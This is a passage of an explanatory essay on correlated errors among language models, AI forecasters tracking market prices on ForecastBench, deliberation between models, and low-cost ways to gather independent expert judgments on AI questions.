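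*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and some answer keys contain mistakes, so even unrelated models would match more often than chance would predict. But this can't easily explain why some pairs matched much more than others.

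Models from the same company shared more errors with one another, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A panel made up of the best model from each company may therefore be less diverse than it looks.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants suited various jobs, and compared the ratings with a person's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. By the formula for the effective number of judgments, 20 such models count as 1.5 independent ones. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because any quirk in the person's ratings shows up as an error shared by all the models.

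Shared errors matter for reviewing as well as forecasting. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated weaker models because it accepted mistakes that it would also have made. An AI reviewer could likewise approve errors that another AI system introduced into a paper. Using a different type of AI system as the reviewer may not prevent this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised AI judges and language models also made correlated errors, but couldn't determine why.

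Forecasters can also be accurate without being independent. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark. Half of the benchmark's questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and the models' instructions usually include a recent market price or crowd forecast. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but the figure is the institute's.

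In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that a forecaster who submitted the market price would score about 71 on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so nearly all their apparent skill came from the market, and they would have done better by copying the price exactly. Of 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher than a copier would. Dominus also says that 442 of 527 entries did worse than the price "they were handed", but that test used a price ten days newer than the one in the instructions.

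A good forecaster and a good market should often agree, so a forecast close to the market price isn't necessarily a copy. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some used them. Still, averaging a market price with nine AI forecasts that follow it counts the market ten times. ForecastBench offers a solution by running the same model without the price and with it, which produces the equivalent of an independent impression and an all-things-considered view.

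### Deliberation between models

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) tested whether models benefit from talking to one another. Their design was similar to that of the Buenos Aires experiment, which Navajas had also worked on. Three small models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each answered alone, then exchanged short messages until they agreed. In most tasks, each then gave a final answer alone.

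The models counted discs in photographs of a jar, judged 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, and forecast World Cup football results. On all four tasks, the consensus was more accurate than the average of the three initial answers. In the jar task, discussion reduced the average squared error by about 16%. Seeing the other models' numbers without discussion also helped, but less.

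The researchers then tested groups of three copies of the same model on the jar and paper tasks. These groups gained nothing from discussion. A developer who has many copies of one model debate each other shouldn't expect the benefits of a varied panel.

On three of the four tasks, one of the models working alone was significantly more accurate than the mixed groups' consensus. Google's model was more accurate for the jar and the football, and Anthropic's for the papers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues argue that a mixed group is still the safer choice because nobody could have known in advance which model would do best. That holds for a new kind of task, but a user with a few dozen scored examples could find out.

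Discussion also removed most of the models' independence. After discussing the sabotage records, they repeated the group's agreed score in 417 of 447 private ratings, so counting these ratings as separate votes would add almost no information beyond the consensus. As with people, organisers need to keep a record of the answers from before the discussion. The study used small models, and larger ones may behave differently, particularly if more capable models share more errors.

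### What the field could adopt cheaply

The easiest change would be to collect people's answers before showing them anyone else's. The committee behind the Singapore Consensus could ask each participant for five research priorities before sending out a draft, then publish the tally next to the final text. This would take each participant perhaps ten minutes, and readers could see which topics had wide support and which the draft had introduced. Organisers of AI timeline surveys could withhold medians from earlier surveys until people have answered, then ask them for their main sources and a prediction of the average answer.

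Workshops could use the IDEA steps with one facilitator and a shared form. Anonymity will be imperfect in a field where colleagues recognise one another's arguments, but a private final answer still lets people disagree without announcing it. A group that wants AI advice could ask models from several companies for answers before showing them its own view or a market price. The group should count agreement among the models as little more than one opinion until it has measured how often they make the same mistakes.

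None of these procedures has a track record on the field's hardest questions. Researchers have run Delphi panels on AI risk, but nobody can yet score the forecasts of catastrophe. Separate reporting of impressions, extremizing and pivoting also seem to be untested on such questions. Survey organisers could test some of these procedures on AI questions that resolve within a year, such as benchmark scores and company revenues. They could randomly assign a few hundred respondents to answer alone, to see the current median, or to read anonymous reasons, and then compare the accuracy of each group's average and of its individual members. Such a trial would show which procedure works best on short-term questions, but anyone who used that procedure to estimate extinction risk would still have to assume that it works for that too.
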